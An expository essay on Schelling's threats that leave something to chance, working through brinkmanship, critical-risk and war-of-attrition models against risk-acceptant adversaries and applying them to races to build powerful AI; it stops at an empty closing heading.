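# Threats that leave something to chance against adversaries who welcome risk

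## Schelling's idea and the different ways of welcoming risk

A threat that leaves something to chance is a threat to raise the risk of a disaster that the threatener does not fully control. In an ordinary threat, one side promises to do harm on purpose if the other misbehaves. The American economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea around 1960 to explain how nuclear powers could still put pressure on each other when neither would choose nuclear war. It has been part of deterrence theory ever since.

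Schelling's idea assumes an adversary who fears the disaster and will back down as it becomes more likely. Some leaders, however, will run a high risk of catastrophe. Their reasons matter because a threat that stops one of them may have no effect on another, or may even push him to act sooner.

### Why a suicidal threat is hard to believe

Most strategic threats would hurt both sides if carried out, which makes them hard to believe. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, illustrated this with two people in a boat. One tells the other to row, or he will tip the boat over and drown them both. The other does not believe him, since drowning would do him no good once the threat had failed. A government that threatens to answer a small invasion with all-out nuclear war has the same problem. Its rival can invade anyway and bet that the government will not choose national suicide in response.

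*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists four ways to make such a threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he will lose by backing down, make the victim unsure what a rational person would do, or seem irrational. Ellsberg thought Hitler really was irrational. Saying "I may" instead of "I will" does not help because, as Schelling pointed out, it admits that the threatener is still free not to act, and the other side will guess that he won't.

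Schelling's answer was for the threatener to leave part of the decision to chance. A man who wants his companion to row can rock their boat. It may then tip over whether he wants it to or not, so the companion has a good reason to start rowing.

Schelling made the same point with two climbers roped together near a chasm, one of whom wants the other to give way. The brink is a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm, and it is uneven, so neither the climbers nor anyone watching can tell exactly how great the danger is at each step. A climber who moves down the slope may slip despite his best efforts and drag his partner with him. If the brink were the sharp edge of a cliff, he could stand on it safely and threaten to jump, but he would be no more believable than the man in the boat. Schelling called the tactic of moving down the slope brinkmanship, "the deliberate creation of a recognizable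 risk of war", and returned to it in the third chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). When both sides use it, it becomes a contest in which each raises the shared risk until one gives way or the disaster happens.

The climber intends to take the risk but does not intend to fall. His threat can therefore be believable when a threat to jump is not, because others need to believe only that he might slip, not that he would choose to die.

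The outcome must also lie partly beyond his control. In a nuclear crisis, Schelling thought, chance could enter through false alarms, mechanical failures, panic or one side's misreading of the other. It could also come from the ordinary workings of government, where a hurried decision may depend on who happens to be in the room. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, likewise count accidents and self-control among the sources of risk. Schelling applied his idea to the American troops in Europe. He saw them as a series of trip wires, each with some chance of setting off a general war, so that the danger grew as an invader advanced. Many people had seen them as a single wire that would either set off a general war or fail to. On Schelling's view, even a small war that the West expected to lose could deter, since it might grow into a large one. The threat would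 also keep its force if the Soviet Union provoked a crisis and no war followed, because, as in Russian roulette, surviving one round gives little reason to think the game safe.

Finally, the risk has to fall when the target complies. Schelling's ideal instrument was a small box containing a roulette wheel that would spin once a day, with a known chance of starting total war, until the other side met the demand. Its owner could not switch it off. In practice, the threatener has to persuade the target that giving way will bring safety. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the 1966 book, Schelling observed that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also believes that stopping will prevent the shot.

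That chapter also distinguishes deterrence from compellence, Schelling's own word. Deterrence aims to keep someone from starting something, and the threatener can set the terms and wait. Compellence aims to make someone act, or stop what he is already doing, so the threatener usually has to begin the punishment and keep it up until the other side responds. A threat of risk suits compellence much better than a threat of certain disaster, because beginning a certain disaster would serve no purpose. In Schelling's example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who presses the accelerator to the floor and tells him to throw the gun out of the window. The speed must frighten the hitchhiker but leave both men likely to survive until he has understood and obeyed.

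*What Deters and Why* (2018), a study from the research institute RAND, distinguishes two ways to deter. Denial makes the forbidden act unlikely to succeed, for instance through strong local defences. Punishment threatens the target with harm even if the act succeeds. A threat that leaves something to chance works as punishment, by exposing the target to a risk of disaster. Denial does not depend on the target's fear of disaster in the same way, so it may still be an option when punishment has stopped working.

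### How much risk a threat needs

Schelling put the size of the threat into a short calculation. Let the target score 0 if it complies, 1 if it defies the threat and gets away with it, and −X if disaster strikes. Let π be the probability that defiance ends in disaster. Defiance is then worth (1 − π) − πX on average, and the target does better to comply when

π > 1/(1 + X).

The right-hand side is the target's critical risk, the probability of disaster at which it is indifferent between defying and complying. If the disaster is nine times as bad for the target as the prize is good, the critical risk is 10%, and the target will comply only if the risk is higher than that. Resolve is the more general term for the highest risk of disaster that either side will run to prevail. The political scientist Robert Powell later built formal models of crises around it.

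In Schelling's calculation, the best threat creates a risk only just above the target's critical risk. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), restating his argument, explain that a strategist must keep the threat small because it can fail, or the threatened disaster can happen by accident. If neither were possible, a large threat would be no worse for the threatener than a small one, because it would never be carried out.

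The threatener therefore needs to know roughly where that point lies, and a target that welcomes danger makes it hard to find.

### Six reasons to accept danger

The term "risk-acceptant" describes the conduct of a leader who runs an unusually high risk, whatever the reason for it. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, criticised scholars who inferred an attitude to risk from a single bold decision, such as the British and French intervention at Suez in 1956. Even a cautious person will choose the uncertain course if the potential gain is large enough.

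A target may welcome risk because the prize is very valuable. If the prize were nine times larger for the target whose critical risk was 10%, it would be as good as the disaster is bad, and the critical risk would rise to 50%. Under Schelling's idea, a threat can still work against such a target, but only at a level of shared danger that the threatener may be unwilling to accept.

Another way to welcome risk is to have a taste for gambling. An even chance of $200 or nothing is worth $100 on average, and someone who prefers it to a certain $100 is risk-seeking in the economists' definition that O'Neill discusses. Suppose a ruler will keep 90 provinces if he complies with a threat, and will have 100 if he defies it successfully or none if disaster strikes. A ruler who cares only about the average will defy the threat at up to a 10% risk of disaster. One who values each outcome at the square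 of the number of provinces will defy it at up to 19%. The prediction is again that the threat needs more risk to work. More danger would attract this ruler only if he enjoyed danger for its own sake, which is a stronger and stranger assumption.

The example depends on being able to count provinces. O'Neill's main objection to using these terms in world politics is that most foreign policy decisions involve several aims with no such common measure, so calling a leader risk-seeking in an absolute sense may be meaningless. It is safer to say that one leader is more inclined to gamble than another.

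People may also gamble because of how they see their position. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and tend to take more chances when every option looks like a loss. A leader may therefore risk a great deal to keep a province but very little to acquire one. If so, a shared risk should stop a new venture more easily than it forces a retreat, and a concession that makes compliance feel less like a loss should reduce the risk needed for the threat to work. Someone with a taste for gambling, by contrast, should take risks in good times as well as bad. In *Who Takes Risks*, Kowert and Hermann (1997) gave 126 people questionnaires on risk and personality. Contrary to prospect theory, some were especially ready to take risks for gains, and others were particularly unwilling to take them when facing losses.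 Personality predicted a good deal of the difference. The subjects were not heads of government, but the result is a reason to treat temperament and framing as separate influences on risk-taking.

Some leaders fear the disaster but do not believe it will happen. A target responds to the risk it perceives, so a leader who sees only a quarter of the true danger, and whose critical risk is 10%, will not give way until the true danger reaches 40%. Seibt (2026), an American army strategist who applied Schelling's idea to Taiwan, considers this one of the idea's main limits, arguing that the threat weakens as Chinese leaders grow more confident that they can manage escalation and win quickly. The threat can be expected to fail until something changes the target's estimate of the odds. Better evidence of the danger could change that estimate at no risk to anyone. Adding to the danger could too,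 but the threatener would then be running a risk that the target does not believe in.

The method depends on the target wanting to avoid catastrophe. As the disaster becomes less terrible to the target, X shrinks and the critical risk rises. If disaster is no worse than compliance, X is 0 and the critical risk is 100%. Schelling's calculation includes the chance that the adversary is one of a few "deviants" who prefer the disaster to giving way. He compared them to burglars who steal for fun and would not be stopped by any penalty of the size available. The prediction is that no amount of shared danger will work against such a leader, so the threatener must turn to denial or find another penalty that the leader does mind.

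The last reason is a belief that the danger will come whatever one does. The earlier target, whose critical risk is 10%, should comply when threatened with a 20% risk of disaster if compliance is safe. But if it expects a 15% risk of the same disaster even after complying, compliance is worth −1.35 on average and defiance −1. It therefore defies the same threat, because complying now reduces the danger less.

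The problem is worse when the target also sees the forbidden act as a way to protect itself. Schelling warned that an enemy who thinks an attack is coming anyway has more reason to do what the threat was meant to prevent, and to do it quickly. His earlier paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), examined whether two rational players could be caught in this way, with each one's fear of the other's fear multiplying a small initial chance of attack. The prediction is that, against such a target, a threat without a believable assurance will fail and may bring the act forward. Such targets are not rare if *What Deters and Why* is right that deterrence fails as often through an aggressor's paranoia and desperation as through opportunism.

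These leaders can look much alike from outside because they all press on in the face of danger. A threatener who mistakes fear of attack for greed, for example, will raise the pressure when reassurance is needed.

### Two ways a threat can backfire

In one sense, a threat backfires when it makes the forbidden act more likely. The clearest example is a leader who expects to be attacked anyway and strikes sooner because of the warning.

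In the other sense, a threat backfires when it raises the total risk of disaster but the target does just what they would have done anyway. This happens with any adversary whose behavior the threat cannot change, whether they are indifferent to catastrophe or refuse to believe it could happen.

Schelling's calculation shows how quickly this second danger can make a threat a bad bargain. Let the threatener score 1 if the target complies, 0 if the target defies it and nothing happens, and −Y if disaster strikes. Let P be the probability that the target will defy the threat regardless. The threat is worth making only if

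(1 − P) − PπY > 0.

Suppose the disaster is 99 times as bad for the threatener as compliance is good. If a 10% risk is enough to make an ordinary target comply, the threat is worth making only while the chance that the target is immovable stays below about 9%. If the ordinary target has a larger prize at stake and complies only at a 50% risk, that limit drops to about 2%. So a threatener who suspects that the adversary welcomes danger has a reason to create more risk, in case the adversary can still be moved, and a reason to create less, in case he can't. If the risk needed to move him is too high to be worth running, given the chance that he is immovable, the threatener does better to make no threat.

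Schelling preferred small risks partly because the enemy may turn out to be unable or unwilling to stop. A threatener who has created a one-in-twenty chance of general war then still has nineteen-to-one odds of escaping it. He admitted that a threat carrying too little risk may not frighten anyone. A bold target can also make threats of this kind. Seibt notes that some analysts expect a risk-acceptant China to threaten escalation, perhaps with strikes on the American homeland, to make Washington back down.

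The question arises for AI because a bid for dominance may endanger everyone, including the bidder. A state or company might try to get ahead of all its rivals by building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, and then lose control of it. Such a bidder has accepted some chance of catastrophe before any rival makes a threat, perhaps because it thinks the prize is immense, doubts the danger, or expects someone else to build the same system anyway. A rival that threatens sabotage, as under the proposed regime of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), would add one more risk to those the bidder has already accepted.

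## Brinkmanship models: how much danger a target will accept

A leader who bids for dominance may cause a catastrophe, win, or back down and keep what he has. We can score catastrophe as 0, dominance as 1, and the status quo as s, a number between 0 and 1. These scores are enough to work out how much danger will stop leaders with different attitudes to risk, and how much danger a rival would be willing to create.

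### The target's critical risk

Two leaders can agree on the scores and still choose differently, because only one of them is content with half of everything. Economists represent this difference with a utility function, u, which turns the score of an outcome into the value a particular leader puts on it. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 for every leader means that they differ only in how they value the scores in between.

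If q is the probability that defiance ends in catastrophe, defiance is worth (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0 on average, which is 1 − q. Compliance is worth u(s) for certain. The target therefore defies the threat when

q < 1 − u(s).

The right-hand side is the target's critical risk, which is Schelling's formula on a new scale. If disaster is nine times as bad for the target as the prize is good, the status quo is worth 0.9 on this scale, and his critical risk is still 10%.

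Suppose the status quo lies halfway between catastrophe and dominance, so s = 0.5. The table compares a risk-neutral target, who cares only about the average score, with a cautious target and a risk-seeking one.

| Target | Utility function | Value of the status quo | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | u = √x | 0.71 | about 29% |
| Risk-neutral | u = x | 0.50 | 50% |
| Risk-seeking | u = x² | 0.25 | 75% |

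The risk-seeking target still ranks catastrophe as the worst outcome. He gambles because he values having half the stakes only a quarter as much as having all of them. Deterring him takes more danger, but it is possible. Even a leader with the extreme function u = x¹⁰, who values the status quo at about a thousandth of dominance, has a critical risk of 99.9% and would comply if he were certain of destruction. Only a target who sees compliance as no better than catastrophe, so that u(s) = 0, has a critical risk of 100% and cannot be deterred at all.

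In practice, a target becomes impossible to deter before its critical risk reaches 100%. A threat that needs a 99.9% risk of disaster is almost the same as a threat of certain disaster, and nobody would believe it. If the target is strongly risk-seeking, improving the status quo may be a better option than threatening more risk. Raising s from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the risk-seeking target's critical risk from 75% to 51%, about the same as the risk-neutral target's at the original status quo.

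The risk of the project itself also affects how large a threat is needed. Suppose a risk-neutral leader believes that his AI project has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe even if no rival interferes. Defiance is then worth 0.8 × (1 − q), and a threatened risk q of 37.5% is enough to stop him, rather than 50%, because the project already carries part of the risk he will accept. If he expects a competitor to build an equally dangerous system anyway, he faces the 20% risk whether or not he backs down, and the threat needed returns to 50%.

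### What the threatener can afford

Suppose the threatener loses nothing if the target complies, 20 if the target defies it and gets away with it, and 100 in a catastrophe. If it makes no threat, the target goes ahead and the threatener loses 20. If it makes a threat that carries a risk q, a defiant target costs it 20 + 80q on average. Let P be the probability of defiance. The threat is worth making only if

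P × (20 + 80q) < 20.

The threatener loses 60 when the target defies a 50% threat, so the threat is worth making only if fewer than one target in three would defy it. With a 75% threat, the loss rises to 80 and the limit falls to fewer than one in four.

The threatener usually cannot tell which kind of target it faces. Imagine ten possible targets, of whom four are cautious, two are risk-neutral, two are risk-seeking and two are indifferent to catastrophe. A threat that carries a 30% risk of catastrophe if defied stops only the four cautious targets, and the threatener loses 26 on average, which is worse than making no threat. A risk just over 50% stops six of the ten, and the average loss is 24. A risk just over 75% stops eight, and the loss falls to 16. The threatener therefore does best with the largest of these threats, although it brings a 15% overall chance of catastrophe. If one of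 the two risk-seekers is instead indifferent to catastrophe, even the largest threat loses 24, and none of the three is worth making.

The risk created by a threat therefore has to be high enough to make the target give way but low enough for the threatener to accept, and there may be no risk that meets both conditions. The minimum is higher when the target likes to gamble, and the maximum falls as the number of targets who would never give way rises. The figures here also favor the threatener, because they treat a rival's dominance as a fifth as bad as catastrophe. If catastrophe were worse by comparison, the threat would be worth making only if fewer targets were defiant.

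### A window that closes during the crisis

Dixit and colleagues looked for this window in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. On their account, the American blockade had to create enough danger to make Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev comply, but no more than President Kennedy could tolerate. Because Khrushchev was putting the same kind of pressure on Kennedy, they modelled the crisis as a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides suffer until one gives up.

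Their game lasts thirteen days. On each day both leaders decide whether to concede. If neither does, catastrophe strikes with a probability that rises from day to day, and if it does not strike, the game continues. The payoff is 1 for winning and −1 for losing. The payoff for catastrophe may be anything from −10 to 0, with every value equally likely, and each leader knows only his own. A leader whose payoff for catastrophe is above −1 would rather have the catastrophe than lose, so one leader in ten will never concede.

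The reasoning is easiest to follow on the last day, when catastrophe is certain unless someone concedes. A leader who defies gains 1 if his opponent concedes and suffers the catastrophe if he does not. A leader who concedes loses 1 unless his opponent also concedes. If the opponent is as likely to concede as to defy, a leader should concede only if catastrophe is more than twice as bad as losing. On earlier days the risk is smaller and a leader can still concede the next day, so only those who fear catastrophe most concede.

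Dixit and colleagues set the risk at 1% on the first day, raised it to fit Kennedy's estimate of 20% or more in the middle of the crisis, and made it climb steeply over the final weekend. The chance of disaster was close to 50% for leaders still holding out on the Saturday, and the cumulative chance over the whole crisis was close to 60%. The three economists stress that their inputs are informed guesses, so the results give only a rough idea of the danger. They varied the highest possible cost of catastrophe between 5 and 20 and found that it made little difference.

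The more important result for a threatener is that rising danger removes the opponents who fear it, so the chance of facing one who will never concede grows as the confrontation becomes more dangerous. Such leaders are a tenth of the total at the start, but more than half of those still in the game by the last two days, when every leader whose cost of catastrophe was above 1.8 has conceded. Dixit and colleagues advise leaders to start with a small risk, raise it gradually and keep revising their view of the opponent, especially near the end, because by their numbers the chance of a concession falls sharply in the last two days.

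An opponent's reasons for holding out are harder to identify. The economists infer from the length of the crisis that both leaders were unusually hard-line, but they acknowledge that both may have underestimated the risk until the near-collisions of the last two days.

### Resolve and uncertainty

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, asked what happens when the United States confronts a small nuclear state that will run great risks. His model turns a state's resolve, R, into a formula. Let w be the value of prevailing, b the cost of backing down and d the cost of disaster. Running a risk R in order to prevail is worth w(1 − R) − dR, and backing down is worth −b. The two are equal when

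R = (w + b) / (w + d).

This ratio is the critical risk again. It divides the difference in payoff between winning and backing down by the difference between winning and disaster. A state with a great deal to lose by giving way can therefore show as much resolve as one that hardly minds disaster, and neither has to be bold by temperament. Powell pointed out that states may hate raising the risk and still do it, because they hate backing down even more.

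He compared a crisis to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The side that will bid more wins, but both sides run the risk at which the loser dropped out. A state that knows it will lose has no reason to enter, so if it is clear who has more resolve, the less resolute side gives way at the start and there is no crisis. This is true even if neither side knows exactly how much risk the other would run, as long as both know who would run more. A crisis occurs only when that is uncertain and each side thinks it may well be the more resolute. Each then learns from the other's persistence that it was too hopeful.

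Uncertainty also keeps the bids low. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A state whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%. It would accept a 10% risk if that made victory certain, but raising its bid slightly makes victory only slightly more likely and adds slightly more danger. The critical risks of 50% and 75% worked out above are upper limits for the same reason. They assume that a target who defies the threat and survives is sure of his prize, and a target who doubts this may give way at a much lower risk.

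American officials at the time worried about "rogue" states that no threat of retaliation would deter. Powell replied that a government would be strictly undeterrable only if it preferred nuclear retaliation to backing down, and he saw little evidence of any such government. He instead defined a rogue state as one with more resolve than most.

A state that welcomes risk is hard to threaten, and in Powell's model it is also well placed to make threats. The tougher the United States believes its opponent to be, the less likely it is to intervene, and the more likely the opponent is to resist if it does. As the opponent's perceived toughness increases, the chance of disaster first rises and then falls. The danger is greatest when it is unclear which side is more resolute, and the United States stays out when the opponent plainly is. Powell concluded that a small nuclear state will usually deter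 the United States from trying to overthrow its government, because that government values its survival more than Washington values its removal.

A threatener might gain by protecting itself against the disaster. If a missile defence removes a proportion e of the expected damage, its loss in a disaster falls from d to (1 − e)d. A state that values victory at 1, loses nothing by backing down and would lose 9 in a disaster has a resolve of 10%. With a defence that is 80% effective, it behaves as if its resolve were 36%, and its opponent becomes more likely to back down.

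But the protected state also intervenes more often and pushes harder, and it is no longer clear which side is more resolute. Powell found that better defences make a nuclear strike on the United States more likely, even after allowing for the missiles they would stop, until the defences are close to perfect. That threshold is higher against tougher opponents. The extra danger comes from the greater risks a state will sensibly take once it has defences, not from overconfidence in them.

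### Force and accidents

In the auction model, leaders choose only how long to hold on. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, added a choice about how much force to use. More force gives a challenger a better chance of winning a limited war but raises the risk that the war will become nuclear. The main result is that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. A sharper trade-off between power and risk makes very violent conflicts rarer and minor ones more common, which strategists call the stability–instability paradox. A defender who is willing to run risks can therefore limit an attack without preventing it.

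Yamamoto (2024) uses the same trade-off in *A new formal model analysis of deterrent to brinkmanship*. In the model, a challenger provokes a defender to get a better bargain, but this raises the risk of accidental war. Deterring the challenger means keeping his provocation below the level that would otherwise benefit him most. *Threading the Needle* (2025) looks for a way around the trade-off, arguing that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent by threatening a limited conventional operation, provided that the operation can succeed without escalating further than the state wants. Such a threat depends more on military success than on shared danger, so it might still work on an opponent who is not afraid of danger.

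Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, disputed the assumption that more force always means more nuclear risk. He reasoned that accidents need time to happen and that evenly matched armies fight the longest, so a war between equals should be the most dangerous. Let p be the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, n the rate at which accidents turn the war nuclear, and α a number that measures how fast conventional fighting settles the matter. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

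n / (n + α / [p(1 − p)]).

If α is 1 and n is 0.4, the chance is about 9% when the armies are equal and about 3.5% when one side has a 90% chance of winning. A state that fears accidents may therefore attack with overwhelming force to end the war quickly. Schram saw this in the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, which crushed a revolution in eight days. The 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan better fits the restraint that Powell's 2015 model predicts.

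Deterrence in Schram's model requires a challenger who would rather not fight and a defender who would fight if challenged. A higher risk of accidents discourages the challenger but also makes the defender less willing to fight. To illustrate both effects with invented numbers in his formulas, suppose each side values the disputed territory at 1, loses 1 for each unit of time spent fighting and would lose 10 in a nuclear exchange, and let α be 1 again. If n is 0.05, the defender needs an army with a 67% chance of winning to deter the challenger. If n is 0.1, a 50% chance is enough. If n is 0.2, the defender needs 67% again, this time because it would not be willing to fight with a weaker army.

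If a challenger is indifferent to nuclear war, his loss in a nuclear exchange is 0, so n drops out of the formula for the force needed to stop him. Extra danger then does not help stop him and only weakens the defender's will to fight.

In Schram's model, wars become rarer as accidents become more likely, but some are avoided because the defender gives in. When neither side values the prize highly, more nuclear risk can make deterrence fail more often, because the challenger can count on the defender to avoid a fight. The model excludes disputes over national survival and crises like the Cuban missile crisis, in which the danger arose without a war. It would therefore be a poor fit for a contest over AI dominance if the rivals thought their survival was at stake.

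### When the risk-taker makes the threat

An aggressor gains a great deal if it can threaten a risk of war as well as war itself. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) models a weak country that can pay a strong one to leave it in peace. If war would hurt both countries and the strong one can threaten only war, the weak one need not pay.

If the strong country can take visible steps that each carry a small chance of war, there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither side can gain by changing alone) in which the weak country hands over as much as peace is worth to it. The aggressor must be able to keep repeating the threat, because a victim pays nothing to a blackmailer who can do harm only a limited number of times. Schwarz and Sonin saw the same pattern in the workplace, where a manager who can only dismiss employees has less power over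 them than one who can also impose small penalties.

Hwang (2025), in *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference*, asked what kind of person would use brinkmanship, and was less optimistic about its chances of success. In his game, a proposer makes an offer in every round, and a vetoer accepts or rejects it. A rejection leaves both with nothing for that round, which is the disaster in this game. Neither player knows how badly the other needs a deal. A proposer who can accept the terms may play safe with an offer that any vetoer would accept. He may instead try a low offer that only a weak vetoer would accept. Hwang calls this brinkmanship because a stronger vetoer will reject it.

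The number η describes the proposer's attitude to risk. It is negative for a risk-seeking proposer, zero for a risk-neutral one and positive for a cautious one. Hwang proved that, when the other conditions allow brinkmanship, it occurs in equilibrium only if η is low enough. In his numerical example, the proposer gambles when η is below about −0.32 and plays safe when it is above about −0.09. Between those values, neither kind of equilibrium exists. A risk-neutral or slightly risk-seeking proposer therefore plays safe in this example.

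The gamble tends to fail because the vetoer thinks about later rounds. If she accepts a low offer, she reveals that she is weak, and every later offer will be lower still. Economists call this a ratchet effect. A weak vetoer will accept only if the first offer makes up for what she will lose afterwards, while a stronger one rejects it and earns a reputation for strength. Hwang concluded that brinkmanship usually fails. One of his examples is the American government shutdown of 2018–2019, which ended without the border wall money President Trump had demanded. The failure rate in the model depends on how many vetoers are weak, so his claim that brinkmanship usually fails rests partly on such cases.

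Only part of this result applies to the threats Schelling had in mind. In Hwang's model, the risk-seeker makes the threat and the vetoer's attitude to risk does not affect the results, so they do not show what happens when someone threatens a risk-seeking target. The disaster in the model is one lost round, after which bargaining continues. A reputation for strength is valuable in such a game, but it would be worth little after a nuclear war. Chance enters only because the proposer does not know whom he is facing. The loss is certain once the vetoer rejects an offer, whereas Schelling's threatener also relies on accidents.

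The fear that one concession will lead to another still applies here, since it lowers the value of compliance. If a risk-neutral target expects later demands to cut that value from 0.5 to 0.3, his critical risk rises from 50% to 70%. A believable promise of no further demands would bring it back to 50% without adding any danger.

Hwang also considered what the side facing brinkmanship can do. The vetoer can announce a precondition at the start and refuse to consider any offer that falls short of it. If she keeps to it, the proposer gains nothing by making low offers to find out how weak she is. The drawback is that she never reaches a deal with a proposer who cannot meet the condition, even where a lower offer would have suited them both.

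### Pretending to be reckless

Each of these calculations needs an estimate of how likely the opponent is to stand firm whatever happens, and opponents have a reason to distort that estimate. *War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo, 2015) models leaders who might be crazy, meaning that they always take the most aggressive option. In its simplest example, country A either attacks country B or keeps the peace. If A attacks, B surrenders or retaliates. If B retaliates, A chooses between an armistice and total war. A sane leader of A prefers the armistice. If B knew that he was sane, it would retaliate against an attack, so he would do better to keep the peace.

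Suppose B thinks there is a 1% chance that A's leader is crazy. B gets 1 from surrender, 0 from total war and w from an armistice, where w is only a little above 1 if B is the weaker country. If w is 1.1, B will retaliate only if it is at least 91% sure that the leader is sane. A sane leader therefore has a reason to attack occasionally, hoping that B will think he is crazy and surrender. In equilibrium, a sane leader attacks about 10% of the time, B retaliates against about 91% of attacks, and the chance of war is about 10%. That is about ten times the chance that the leader is crazy, and in about nine of every ten wars he is sane.

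The multiplication depends on B's weakness. If w is 2, the same suspicion leads to war only 1% of the time.

B should not conclude too much from an attack. In Acharya and Grillo's model, when w is 1.1, an attack ought to raise B's estimate that the leader is crazy from 1% to only 9%, because sane leaders make most of the attacks. In Dixit and colleagues' missile-crisis model, holding out until the last two days raised the chance that a leader was immovable from 10% to more than half. Holding out is stronger evidence because it is more dangerous. A sane leader in the first model can attack and still settle for an armistice, while a leader who held out in the second faced a growing chance of catastrophe every day. Bold words and first moves are therefore weaker evidence of a leader's resolve than the risks he has actually taken.

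Pretending to be crazy does not always help a leader. When both leaders are only slightly suspected of being crazy, each pretends some of the time, but neither gains on average because each becomes more aggressive to discourage the other. When one leader is already thought fairly likely to be crazy, he gains by always acting crazy, though he may not try it at all if his opponent is also thought likely enough to be crazy. Pretending is therefore most useful to a leader whom others already half believe to be reckless, who is also the leader whose true critical risk they most need to know.

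## Race models in which the danger falls on everyone

In most brinkmanship models, a target that gives way is safe from the disaster. A race to build powerful AI may not offer that safety, because a system that escapes its makers' control could ruin a country that stayed out of the race as well as the one that built it. Theorists disagree about whether a greater danger of this kind slows the race, speeds it up or makes no difference. Their disagreement matters to anyone who hopes to deter a bid for AI dominance by raising the risk of disaster, because some kinds of added risk would not affect the bidder's choice.

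### Winning by cutting safety

The philosophers and AI researchers Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the first formal model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

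When none of the n teams knows any team's capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or complete safety if that figure is above 1. With μ at 1, two bitter enemies face a 50% risk of disaster and five face an 80% risk. Halving the enmity between the two enemies removes the risk. Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If each of the two enemies learns its own capability, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it.

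In this model, a worse disaster makes the teams more careful. If disaster goes from being as bad as losing to being twice as far below victory as losing is, e falls from 1 to 0.5 and the two enemies stop taking risks. They respond because each team's own carelessness creates the danger, so each can reduce it by taking more care.

### How the catastrophe cancels out

The finance scholar David Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, revised in May 2026, came to a much darker conclusion. Two states are racing to deploy AGI, AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. The AGI is worth V if it is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend, and the probability of that is π. If it is not aligned, the catastrophe costs each state D. The state that deploys first, the leader, pays an investment cost I. The other state, the follower, receives a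 share S of the value. Their average payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state should deploy first if leading is worth more than following. The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when we set them equal. What remains is the preemption threshold, the value of AGI above which each state wants to get in first:

I / [(1 − 2S)π].

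A state with no rival would ask a different question, which is whether deployment is worth more than nothing. Setting the leader's payoff to zero gives the survival threshold:

[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

Let I be 10 and π be 0.5, and let the follower get nothing, so that S is 0. The preemption threshold is then 20, however bad the catastrophe would be, and the survival threshold is 20 + D. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". Its width is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, which here is D. (Tan's own formula subtracts them in the opposite order, but his conclusion that the region grows with D is correct.)

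If D is 100, an AGI worth 60 falls well inside the region. The leader can expect to lose 30 by deploying it, but a state that lets its rival deploy can expect to lose 50. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, since neither would lose anything, but each would rather deploy first than let its rival do so.

States deploy at 20 whether D is 10 or 1,000, so a wider suicide region does not mean that they deploy sooner. A larger D only means that the harm outweighs the gain in more of the deployments they would have made anyway.

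The players in Tan's model are risk-neutral and fear the catastrophe in proportion to its size, so a race can occur even when no player welcomes risk. They keep racing because they think the catastrophe may happen whatever they do.

Tan contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that holds back from a first strike survives. Waiting is then worth about 0 instead of −(1 − π)D. A state should strike only if the prize is worth more than [I + (1 − π)D]/π, where π is now the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons. With the same numbers, that threshold is 20 + D, so a worse war makes a first strike less attractive. The contrast disappears for a state that expects to be attacked anyway, like the one Schelling warned about.

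### When greater danger speeds up the race

The catastrophe no longer cancels if a state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Call the two chances of alignment, as that state sees them, π(self) and π(rival). By deploying first, the state now gains the prize and also lowers the chance of catastrophe. Tan calls this second gain the saviour premium. If the follower gets nothing, the preemption threshold becomes

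[I − D(π(self) − π(rival))] / π(self).

Let I be 10 again, and suppose the state thinks its own AI has a 0.5 chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 0.4 chance. The threshold is 20 if a catastrophe would do no harm (D = 0), 10 if D is 50, and 0 if D is 100. When D is 100, the state is willing to deploy an AGI with no economic value solely to keep its rival from deploying a more dangerous one.

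If a state believes it is more careful than its rival, learning that AI is more dangerous than it thought will lead it to deploy sooner, unless its opinion of the rival also changes. The state doesn't have to be right about its own safety. Two rivals can each believe they are the careful one, in which case both hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of three AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI.

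The effect reverses when a state believes its own AI is riskier than its rival's. If it gives its own AI a 0.4 chance and its rival's 0.5, its threshold rises from 25 when D is 0 to 50 when D is 100. Danger therefore restrains a state that knows it is the more reckless one, though such a state would probably have changed its methods already.

### Danger that depends on the target

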